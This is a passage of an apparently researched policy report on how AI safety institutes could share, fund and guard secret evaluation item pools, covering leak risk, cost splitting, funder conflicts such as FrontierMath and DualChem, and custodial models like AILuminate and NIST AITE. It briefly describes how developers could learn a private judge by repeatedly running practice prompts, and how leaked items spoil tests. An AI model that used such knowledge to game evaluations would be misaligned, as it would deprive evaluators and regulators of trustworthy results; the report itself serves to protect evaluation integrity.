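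Figures for computer security support a smaller pool. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the chance that a typical organisation has a significant security incident within a year at 9.3%, and at 10.9% in the public sector. If p were 10.9%, the cheapest pool would have four members, each paying about $850,000. This figure is probably too high for theft, because most such incidents would never touch the test items, but it leaves out prompts that a developer logs during an ordinary test. These figures only narrow p to between 0.5% and 11%, so the best size could be anywhere from four to fifteen members.

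The assumption that members leak independently is also doubtful, because they may use the same custodian, supplier and developer's interface. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) looked at the 50 largest incidents that hit several organisations at once, and found that the costliest usually spread through trusted access or shared data. For six members with a p of 3%, the pool's yearly risk would be 3% if they always leaked together and 18% if no two ever leaked in the same year. The formula gives 17%, which is close to the worst case for a given p.

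Some leaks have little to do with the number of members. If there is an extra 10% chance each year that the items leak from the custodian's own store, the cheapest pool costs about $540,000 per member. It also grows from six members to eight, because each extra member adds less risk when the items might leak anyway.

More members will probably mean more test runs, though, and so more exposures. Even the scores reveal some information about the items over time. By 2024, organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of the ARC reasoning test, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If p rises with the number of members, the best pool is smaller than the formula gives.

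Real members also differ in what they stand to lose. With p at 3%, a regulator that would lose $4 million from false scores would do best in a pool of three, while a research body that would lose only $250,000 would prefer about sixteen. Some members are also more careful than others. Five members who each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the items have a 2.5% chance of a leak between them. If they admit a sixth whose chance is 10%, the total rises to 12%, and each of the original five is about $95,000 a year worse off, even though the newcomer pays a full share.

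Members' roles in the Network's joint tests can be uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of three of these exercises and notes what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the one on AI agents. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Both translated and annotated material, and Kenya also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

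The records may be incomplete, and Canada and Kenya may have chosen these roles. But if the items in such an exercise were secret, translators would have to read them even if their institute never ran a test. This would increase the risk of a leak, and the institute would get less from the pool than it does in the model. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the tests it had helped build.

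*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests formal membership tiers for the Network, in which associate members would get only selected shared resources. Tiers would let a pool share its most valuable items with fewer members, but it would then have to charge members different amounts.

### When every tester relies on the same pool

More seriously, the model adds up what each member loses after a leak but does not account for all of them going wrong at once.

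Suppose six bodies keep six separate pools, each with a 3% yearly chance of a leak. The chance that at least one pool leaks is about 17%, the same as for a single pool shared by all six. But with separate pools, the other five bodies would usually still get valid results, and a much higher score on one body's test would raise questions. The chance that all six pools leak in the same year is less than one in a billion, if the leaks are independent. With a shared pool, there is a 17% chance that all six bodies are wrong at once. Their results would also agree, so a government might treat six passes for the same model as six separate confirmations, even though they all came from the same test items.

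We can model this by letting D grow with membership. If each extra member adds a tenth of the original D to everyone's loss, the best pool size falls from six members to five when p is 3%, and from fifteen to nine when p is 0.5%. The danger of a shared error therefore matters most for well-protected pools, which would otherwise grow large. The tenth is a guess, like the other figures.

Errors in a single pool of test items can mislead every institute that uses it, even if nothing leaks. If several institutes had relied on FrontierMath before its revision, its errors would have affected all of them. Shared scoring methods carry the same risk. Adan and colleagues report that in the Network's exercise on AI agents, automatic judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Institutes that relied on it would all have made the same mistakes.

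A shared test may also reward the wrong things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, a series of benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Each benchmark weighted six abilities, such as coding, reasoning and safety, and the customers had their own needs. The developers never saw the weights, but they learned from their scores which abilities the benchmarks rewarded. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

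Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its results partly follow from the rules they wrote into it. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in reality. If every institute tests chemistry with the same questions, developers may learn to do well on that style of question, and no institute will have a different test to show what the shared questions miss.

### Smaller pools, a common core or shared methods

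One remedy is to have more than one shared pool. With a p of 3%, ten bodies would each pay about $465,000 for a single pool, but about $448,000 if they split into two pools of five, so they would save money and gain an independent check. With a p of 0.5%, splitting would cost each body about $76,000 a year more, which may still be worth paying for the check. The two pools would need different item writers and custodians, or one careless supplier could compromise both.

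Fully separate pools give the most independence, but they save nothing. And if two institutes get different scores for the same model, the cause could be a leak or a difference in difficulty between their pools.

A common core is a compromise in which each organization combines a small set of shared items with its own private ones. *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools* (Hope, Kluth and colleagues, 2021) describes how British medical schools used this design. An alliance of the schools offered 60 multiple-choice questions in each of two academic years, and thirty schools took part. They included an average of about 53 of these questions in their final exams and set the rest of the exams themselves.

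The shared questions showed differences between schools that no school could have seen from its own exam. A pass mark that failed 5% of students at the highest-scoring schools would have failed up to 40% at the lowest-scoring ones. But each school chose which questions to use, so Hope and colleagues could compare exactly only 13 schools that shared 41 questions in the first year and 14 that shared 48 in the second. AI testers could avoid this by making everyone use the whole core.

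A core saves less money than one might expect. Suppose six bodies each need 864 items to measure a 10% failure rate to within 2 percentage points.

| Arrangement | Items to write in total | Shared items that one body could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate pools | 5,184 | 0 |
| Core of 200, the rest private | 4,184 | 200 |
| Core of 432, the rest private | 3,024 | 432 |
| One shared pool | 864 | 864 |

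On the earlier assumptions, an accepted expert question costs $1,400 to write and review. Sharing the core of 200 questions would save the six bodies a total of $1.4 million when they build their pools, compared with about $6 million for full sharing. The main reasons to have a small core are comparison and safety. If the core leaked and a model then answered all 200 questions correctly, its measured failure rate would drop only from 10% to 7.7%. Each body could also see that the model failed 10% of the private questions and none of the shared ones, which would be a clear warning of a leak if the two sets were equally hard.

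However, the core allows only rough comparisons between models. With 200 items, a failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A larger core would be more precise and save more money, but a leak would do more damage.

A group can also let its members decide what to share, instead of fixing the size of the core. *Good exams made easy* (Hochlehnert, Brass and colleagues, 2012) describes an alliance of 28 European medical faculties whose database held about 90,000 exam questions. The faculties shared the software, whose first version had cost nearly €450,000, but each question's author decided who else could use it. Only 19% of the questions were open to every member, but that was still more than 17,000, far more than most faculties could write alone. Some authors wanted their questions for local use only, and AI testers may well feel the same about their best items.

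The most cautious option is to share methods and keep all the items private. In July 2026 the Network completed its first joint guidance for outside evaluators, as announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers how to choose an existing test, set up the model, score the replies and record the results. It doesn't cover how to build new tests, so an institute that needs secret items has to get help writing them elsewhere.

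A tester can also publish sample items that it never uses for scoring. The language benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) publishes about 10 to 20 such grammar items per language, along with its methods and results, so that outsiders can see what the test is like. Sharing this material gives other institutes no scored items to leak, but it also does little to reduce the cost of writing, reviewing and guarding those items.

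### What the institutes should share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a way to make such decisions separately for each type of information. It covers what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the Network. These two had the most to share because they had the best access to the leading AI companies.

Thurnherr gives three reasons in favour of sharing:

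- It helps countries agree on standards. Companies then face fewer conflicting demands, and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.
- It builds trust, because it shows the other members that the two institutes take their responsibility seriously.
- It spares institutes from doing the same work twice, so that more of them can contribute to new research.

The main arguments against sharing concern leaks. Companies may stop cooperating if an institute passes on their secrets. Rivals or criminals could use leaked information to build more capable systems or to misuse existing ones, and the odds of a leak rise with the number of recipients. Thurnherr also says that sharing takes time and that it is hard to change course once several institutes have adopted a strategy. Sharing could also lead to a research "monoculture", whereas in a young field it is useful for several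 groups to check the same thing in different ways.

For information that seems worth sharing, Thurnherr then asks whether it includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The answers sort it into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the Network |
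| "Gray Area" | Detailed evaluation methods and tested tasks, early research, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets | Don't share with the Network for now, though perhaps with a trusted ally |

Test items fall into the gray area. Thurnherr thinks that sharing tested tasks would let more institutes run evaluations, but warns that criminals could use leaked tasks to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. That is a good reason to be careful with questions about chemical weapons. It doesn't apply to most secret mathematics problems, which contain no company secrets and wouldn't help criminals. An institute could share these problems freely under Thurnherr's two criteria, but they would be worthless as a test once a developer had trained on them.

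Evaluators who share a pool of test items also need to ask whether a leak would ruin the measurement. The Canadian AI Safety Institute raises this concern in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a piece for the Network published by Canada's innovation department, ISED. The piece favours openness in general but would withhold test sets at risk of contamination, as well as dangerous material and methods for breaking a model's safeguards. It would let trusted bodies, such as governments and other evaluators, see more than the public does, under suitable controls.

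Thurnherr warns that the three groups are broad and that the framework will need frequent changes. The framework also can't be used to decide how many partners should receive an item, because it sorts information by type and treats the Network as a single recipient. The Canadian institute argues for withholding a large part of any test set, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training data, but ISED describes the exact amount to withhold as an open question among evaluators.

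## Dividing the bill and limiting the funders' influence

The calculations so far have split the cost of a shared pool equally, which is fair only if the members use it equally. A small institute may want a quick check of each new model, while a large one that measures rare failures needs several times as many items. If both pay the same, the small one may do better on its own. If the members can't raise enough money, they may need funding from the developers whose models they want to test.

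### Splitting the bill by use

Suppose that three members need 200, 600 and 1,000 items, and that each item costs $300. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so the group has to buy only 1,000 items, for $300,000. If they split the bill equally, each member pays $100,000. The member that needs 200 items could buy them alone for $60,000, so it has no reason to join.

The members can instead divide the items into layers and split the cost of each layer among those who use it.

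| | Total cost | Small member | Medium member | Large member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–200 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Items 201–600 | $120,000 | – | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Items 601–1,000 | $120,000 | – | – | $120,000 |
| **Each member's bill** | **$300,000** | **$20,000** | **$80,000** | **$200,000** |
| Cost of buying alone | $540,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |

Economists call this the airport problem, because a runway must be long enough for the largest aircraft while small planes need only part of it. The layered bills equal what game theorists call the Shapley value. If the members join one at a time and each pays for the items it adds, a member's Shapley value is its average payment over all the possible orders. The small member pays $60,000 if it joins first and nothing if anyone else is already there. It comes first in a third of the orders, so its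 average is $20,000.

Charging in proportion to the number of items is easier to explain. The bills would be about $33,000, $100,000 and $167,000, and every member would still save money. But the two smaller members would help pay for 400 items that only the largest one uses. Giving every member the same saving, which also sounds fair, would save each of them $80,000, so the others would have to pay the smallest member $20,000 to join.

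Storage, security and staff are different because even the smallest pool needs them. They cost $370,000 a year in the earlier budgets. If the three members split that equally, the small member would pay about $143,000 in the first year, including its items, compared with $430,000 on its own. Even if they split all costs equally, at about $223,000 each, the small member would still pay much less than it would alone. Layering therefore matters most when items are expensive compared with the cost of guarding them.

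### Free riders and the bill for a leak

A member could also say that it needs only 200 items and then rely on the results that the largest member publishes. The custodian can stop a member from running items it hasn't paid for, but anyone can read a public score. Each institute therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay. The group could share its results only with paying members, but a warning about a dangerous model is most useful when everyone can read it.

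Some free riding is harmless. An outsider who only reads the scores never holds the items and so can't leak them. A new member might pay $20,000 once but have a 3% chance each year of leaking the whole set. That risk raises the expected cost of replacing the set by as much as $9,000 a year. At that rate, it would cancel out the member's contribution in a little over two years, even before counting the harm from false scores. If a small institute mainly wants the results, sending them for free may be cheaper for everyone than admitting it as a member.

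The members also need to agree in advance who pays for new items after a leak. If nobody can tell where the leak came from, they can use the same layers again. If the custodian traces it to one member, a capped penalty with a large discount for prompt reporting would probably work better than charging that member the full $300,000. The full charge would give everyone a strong reason to be careful, but few small institutes would accept a possible bill 15 times their contribution. A member facing that bill would also be tempted to hide the leak, and the others would go on using spoiled items.

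Members could also pay into a common fund. If each of the three has a 3% yearly chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 8.7%. Contributions totaling about $26,000 a year would then cover the average yearly loss. A leak in the first year would leave the fund more than $270,000 short, so the members would have to promise to top it up.

### Paying in questions

A member that is short of cash could write items instead of paying. If each accepted item counted for $300, the small member in the example could cover its share with 67 items. This would suit an institute with a small budget but good specialists, or one that works in languages the others lack.

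British medical schools already pool questions through the Medical Schools Council Assessment Alliance, the partnership behind the shared final-exam questions described earlier. Two questions from each participating school would have been enough to fill a year's set. The alliance shows that institutions will pool questions, but it is less useful for deciding what each member should owe, because AI testers' needs differ more than those of medical schools, which all need much the same exam.

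A pool that accepts test items instead of money has to decide how much each one is worth. If every item counts the same, members will tend to send easy ones, which are much cheaper to write. They might also send items they have already run on several models. The custodian should give credit only for items that pass review, and ask who has seen each one. A developer shouldn't pay in items, because it would know part of the test in advance.

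The contributor also needs a written right to use the pool. Kenya seems not to have had such a right for the tests it helped the Network build.

### Governments, dues and sponsors

Government budgets are the simplest source of money for safety institutes. They depend on politics rather than on developers' goodwill, and CAISI's $10 million a year has to cover far more than writing questions. In 2024 IAPS proposed joint funding for the Network to pay for a secretariat and help poorer members take part in working groups. The proposal didn't mention buying test items, but the same fund could pay for them. IAPS also suggested limiting AI companies to observer status, to prevent them from capturing the Network or appearing to.

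MLCommons does almost the opposite, since companies can vote and government bodies can only observe. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, a company with at least 500 employees paid $90,000 to join and another $90,000 a year, before an increase planned for June 2025. Smaller companies paid $18,000 for each, and academics joined free. Government bodies paid the same rates as companies, except that those less than five years old could pay the smaller companies' rate whatever their size. The yearly dues of five or six large companies would cover the $482,500 yearly budget for safety prompts worked out earlier, but MLCommons also has many other benchmarks to support.

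Paying these dues doesn't give developers access to the secret test. MLCommons gives no developer advance access to the prompts or to the model that judges the replies, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). After the official test, developers get a grade report but can't see which items their model failed. Even members can't get the data used to train the judging model, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

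Companies can still influence what the test measures. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the working group's contributors. The group is also open to non-members, so a company can take part without paying dues. If a developer persuaded such a group to leave out a hazard that its model handles badly, it would gain more than it could by seeing a few hundred prompts. There is no sign that this has happened with AILuminate, but keeping the prompts secret wouldn't prevent it.

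AILuminate also has sponsors. For its first release, MLCommons chose developers mainly by public interest and worked with them to select one leading model and one cheaper one. It also offered sponsors the option of appearing in the public results. Appearing doesn't guarantee a good grade, but a sponsor with a safe model could accept for the publicity, while one with a worse model could decline and hope that MLCommons didn't pick it anyway. MLCommons could reduce this advantage by marking the systems included because of sponsorship.

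When asked about conflicts of interest, MLCommons cites its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several suppliers. These are real safeguards, especially the use of several suppliers, which means no single one controls the test. MLCommons also sees little long-term incentive to cheat. That is harder to accept, because a developer that wants to sell a model this year has an obvious reason to want a good grade.

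### Scale AI and DualChem

A testing body can also find a partner to bear part of the cost. In February 2025 Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISI to develop tests together. Scale AI would test models for developers of any size, who could choose whether to share their results with CAISI and its foreign counterparts. Scale AI argued that this arrangement would spare governments the expense of building their own testing infrastructure.

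The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve useful or harmful ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI tested about 30 models. The models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered a question even when they identified it as possibly dangerous.

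The partners work under a cooperative research and development agreement. US law lets a federal agency contribute staff, equipment and other resources to such an agreement, but not pay its partner. At the $1,400 per expert question assumed earlier, writing and reviewing 600 questions would cost $840,000, or about 8% of CAISI's yearly budget. In return for its work, Scale AI gets a joint project it can show to customers and access to the government's knowledge of the risks.

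Those customers have included developers, so the company has the same conflict of interest as other suppliers that work for both sides. Also, if developers can decide whether to share their results, governments may mostly see the good ones. This matters less for DualChem, since Scale AI tested a wide range of models itself. For later tests, CAISI could ask for every result as a condition of the partnership.

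Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that it was essential to use questions the models had never seen. But if most of the 30 models ran on their developers' machines, those developers have now received the questions. CAISI did not have to pay to write DualChem the first time, but the agreement would need a term on who pays to replace leaked questions.

### FrontierMath: when a developer pays for the test

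Epoch AI also needed outside money for FrontierMath, its mathematics test. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which paid for 300 problems and provided technical expertise.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company and had asked before the announcement, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. At that event, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, while every other model on the market scored less than 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

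Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this either. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems or put them into common online tools, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post. After the post appeared in January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments and said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI laboratory was paying, but had not named it.

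The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Epoch AI later acknowledged that nothing in it prevented staff from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI had not named the laboratory, but Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a slightly different account in *What is Epoch?* (2025), writing that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding to contributors who explicitly asked.

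Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Some commenters asked for a written promise, while one of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. If its researchers could run the test whenever they liked, they could compare many versions of a model and develop the ones that scored best.

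When OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024, Epoch AI could not verify it, because Epoch AI was still preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the December result came from a version with more computing power, OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI had used an updated set of problems. Still, people who had just learned of OpenAI's special access had reason to suspect cheating.

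The holdout grew slightly from the planned 50 problems to 53, as Epoch AI stated in a post reproduced by Lightnews. The same post disclosed that UK AISI was funding Epoch AI's own evaluations, so government money was helping to check a test that a developer had paid for. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set, called Tier 4. By the time GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gave this breakdown:

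| Set | Problems | Problems OpenAI could read | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The split let Epoch AI check for an unfair advantage. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. But in Tier 4, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

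This is mildly reassuring, but the test is weak. With only 53 held-out problems, an advantage of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be mistaken for chance. OpenAI could also read those problems and might have worked out some of the answers, so they aren't a clean comparison. The Tier 4 arrangement is better because OpenAI got neither the problem nor the solution for 20 items, but so few items can reveal only a very large advantage.

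### What Epoch AI changed

In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. In *What is Epoch?*, he committed Epoch AI to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access, for instance by publishing a benchmark or charging any company a fee to use it. Epoch AI would also name a benchmark's funders before releasing it and tell every contributor who they were.

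After the June 2026 revision, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI also paid for a data audit of FrontierMath in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. If that audit led to the revision, OpenAI's money helped correct errors that had affected every developer's scores. Developer funding can therefore improve a test for everyone, but in this case OpenAI was also the only developer that could read the problems.

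The new policy shaped a later benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, which began with a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Anyone can read the problems, so there are no secret questions to leak, but companies have to pay for the verifiers, the programs that check solutions. Epoch AI promises in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to sell access on the same terms to everyone and never exclusively. The fees help pay for new problems, which are needed because each problem has to leave the benchmark once it is solved.

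A secret pool could set its fees in a similar way. If one test run has a 1% chance of leaking a set that costs $300,000 to replace, the average replacement cost is $3,000 per run. The fee should cover that as well as staff and computing. If the developer pays, it should pay before it knows the result, and the price shouldn't depend on the result. Otherwise, the testing body may be tempted to skew results to please a good customer.

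Equal access doesn't guarantee a balanced set of funders. OpenAI is the only buyer of the verifiers so far, according to Epoch AI, although anyone can buy them and OpenAI doesn't own the benchmark. Other companies can read the problems and news about solutions for free, so they may see no need to pay for the verifiers.

Epoch AI has other funders it can rely on. It received $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and it has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. But Epoch AI also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. Testing bodies should disclose such investments along with their funders, because a bad test result could lower the value of shares they own.

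### A proposal to make the industry pay

If every leading developer has to contribute, no single one can threaten to take away the whole budget. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something close to this in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for an American standards body with "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to hire technical experts and pay for computing power. He gives no figure and doesn't say how the companies would divide the bill.

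The new body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their leading models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a requirement for selling such models in the United States. Smaller developers and academics whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt.

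Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite that report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* and add that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved. Both plans were still proposals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

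One argument for industry money is the cost of replacing questions. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first and replacing those that are outdated or too easy. If the body replaced the whole pool of expert questions in the earlier budget four times a year, writing and review would cost about $6.7 million a year, two-thirds of CAISI's budget. Some questions would last longer than a quarter, which would lower the cost, but this figure covers only one pool in one subject.

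Dividing a levy raises the same problem as dividing the cost of a shared pool. Equal fees would be hardest for the smallest of the leading developers to afford. Fees based on revenue would be easier for those developers to pay, but the largest companies would provide most of the money. If the fees were voluntary, the largest companies could influence the tests by threatening to leave. A fee set by law for several years would give them less power over the budget, though they could still lobby to change the law.

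The proposed order of work also creates a conflict of interest. Hassabis would have the body develop its first tests in consultation with the leading developers, presumably including his own company, and only later write its own held-out tests without them. Companies would therefore be paying for tests they had helped design in the early years, when the body most needed to show its independence. It could avoid some of this by setting aside part of the first year's money for secret items and hiring the writers itself, even if it consulted developers on the rest of the test.

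## Deciding who may hold, see and use the items

A body that helps pay for a shared pool may only want the scores, so it may not need to read the items. The custodian can keep the items to itself and run every test, or it can give each member a copy. The members can also build and run a test together. These arrangements differ in how many people could leak the items and how well members can check the results.

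| | Custodian runs every test | Members hold copies | Members build or run a test together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can read the items** | The custodian's staff, writers and reviewers | Staff at every member as well | Anyone who writes, translates, runs or checks part of the test |
| **Who can leak them** | The custodian, its suppliers and any developer that receives the prompts | Each member and its contractors as well | Every partner that handles the items, and any developer that receives them |
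| **What members lose** | The chance to check the items or change how the test runs | Control over other members' copies | Speed, and control over what their partners keep |

### When the custodian runs every test

AILuminate works this way, though MLCommons also gives developers material to practise on. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Licence for the prompts | Judge of the replies | May anyone publish the results? |
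|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open (CC BY 4.0) | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

For the official test, a cloud service sends the secret prompts one at a time to the model, which must be available online, and collects the replies. Other members of the consortium therefore never handle the prompts, but whoever hosts the model receives all 12,000.

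MLCommons describes the demo prompts as a 10% random sample of the official test, which would make a tenth of the secret prompts public. This is probably a mistake, since the same page lists all 12,000 official prompts as confidential and only the practice prompts as public. A custodian should state exactly which items are secret.

A developer using the online practice test can't see the private judge, but it can run the practice prompts, change its model and run them again. After enough rounds it may learn which responses the judge accepts. A custodian offering the practice test should limit the number of runs, or use a slightly different judge for the official test.

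MLCommons also controls what people may publish. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing results from the demo or practice versions. A company may discuss its practice results internally if it labels them unofficial and names the version. If it advertises an official grade, it must give the language, the benchmark version and the date it looked up the result. It may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language.

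These rules stop a developer from advertising a practice score as an official grade. But they also stop a university or safety institute from publishing practice results that cast doubt on an official grade. A shared pool could make an exception for members that have no stake in the model.

In the summer of 2026, NIST launched a broader service called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can take part in two ways, according to its road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026). A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and NIST measures how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST acts as a neutral host, so data providers don't have to show their datasets to one another.

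This limits the damage one careless participant can do. In the earlier leak model, any member could spoil the whole pool, but a data provider in AITE holds only its own dataset. A break-in at NIST could still expose everything.

AITE is at an early stage. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on variants in the human genome and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. None of them covers dangerous abilities. NIST started with results from a single example model and plans to grow in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks or datasets. In the early phases it will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much good those tests are likely to do. It takes models in the order they arrive.

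According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects all submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for unclassified material that agencies must still safeguard. However, the road map lists security good enough for operational data of this kind as a goal for the finished programme, so a data provider should ask which protections are already in place. It should also ask where the models run, because the road map refers to submitting models, while under the FAQs a model need only work with NIST's interface. If a company can keep its model on its own servers, NIST will have to send the data there.

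NIST posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, so a company cannot hide a bad score. But NIST warns that results on such a small number of tasks may not hold for new ones.

When only the custodian runs the test, members have to trust that it does so correctly. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows how easily a competent tester can make mistakes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic, on the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, and their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. The three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how the software extracted an answer from the reply and how long the model could reason. Singapore's score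 then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

If one of them had been the sole custodian of a secret test, the others might have seen the 89.9% score and had no way to find the fault. A custodian can reduce this risk by publishing its testing software and settings without the items. It can also run a public benchmark with the same software, so that members can compare the score with their own. Neither step would reveal mistakes in the secret items, like those that went unnoticed in FrontierMath. To help find such mistakes, the custodian could let one or two reviewers from each member read a sample of the items on its premises.

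### When members hold copies

A member with its own copy can check the items, change the settings and calculate scores its own way. CAISI seems to have had this freedom with the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The ARC Prize Foundation has already sent the semi-private set to commercial developers' interfaces, but it keeps the fully private set for the final scoring of its competition.

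OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 79% of the semi-private puzzles, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 63% and DeepSeek's model solved 46%. CAISI averaged the scores across puzzles instead of using the foundation's official method, so it must have had either the puzzles or a result for each one. It doesn't say which it had, or on what terms.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model, whose weights are public, on cloud hardware it had set up itself. If CAISI had its own copy of the puzzles, it could test the model without sending them to DeepSeek. This is a major advantage of holding a copy, especially for a tester that doesn't trust the developer to delete the prompts. But the cloud company's machines still processed the puzzles, so the tester has to trust that company instead.

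The American models in the comparison don't have public weights, so CAISI probably sent the puzzles to servers it did not control. When the foundation tests such models itself, it requires every company to agree to keep none of the data, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*. It also keeps web search turned off, because a model might put part of a puzzle into a search query, and it says it doesn't test every model partly because it needs to limit exposure. The policy doesn't cover what another testing body must do when it uses the same puzzles. If CAISI protected the puzzles less well than the foundation does, the foundation's precautions would have been partly wasted.

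The custodian of a shared pool should therefore apply the same rules to every member's tests as to its own, and count all runs together. Otherwise, ten members could each stay within their limit but together expose an item ten times as often as any of them realised.

Like the foundation, a custodian could also divide its items into two sets. It would give members the items that developers' systems had already processed and keep unused ones for its own tests. Members could still examine real items and try out their software, but a careless member could leak only the items already most at risk.

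### When partners build or run a test together

The Network has held three joint testing exercises. The first was the pilot on Llama. The second took place in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), and the third was on AI agents (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). The second and third exercises each had two parts.

| Exercise | Led by | Test material | Work by other members |
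|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Three public benchmarks | Discussed the design and results |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Parts of AILuminate and a Japanese dataset, and an adapted test of prompt injection | Translated or checked prompts in ten languages, and reviewed the replies; Australia repeated one language |
| Hacking, February 2025 | UK | A public benchmark and an internal French one | Japan and South Korea translated; several others analysed results |
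| Agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Singapore | About 1,500 tasks | France and Kenya wrote new tasks; Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations; six countries translated |
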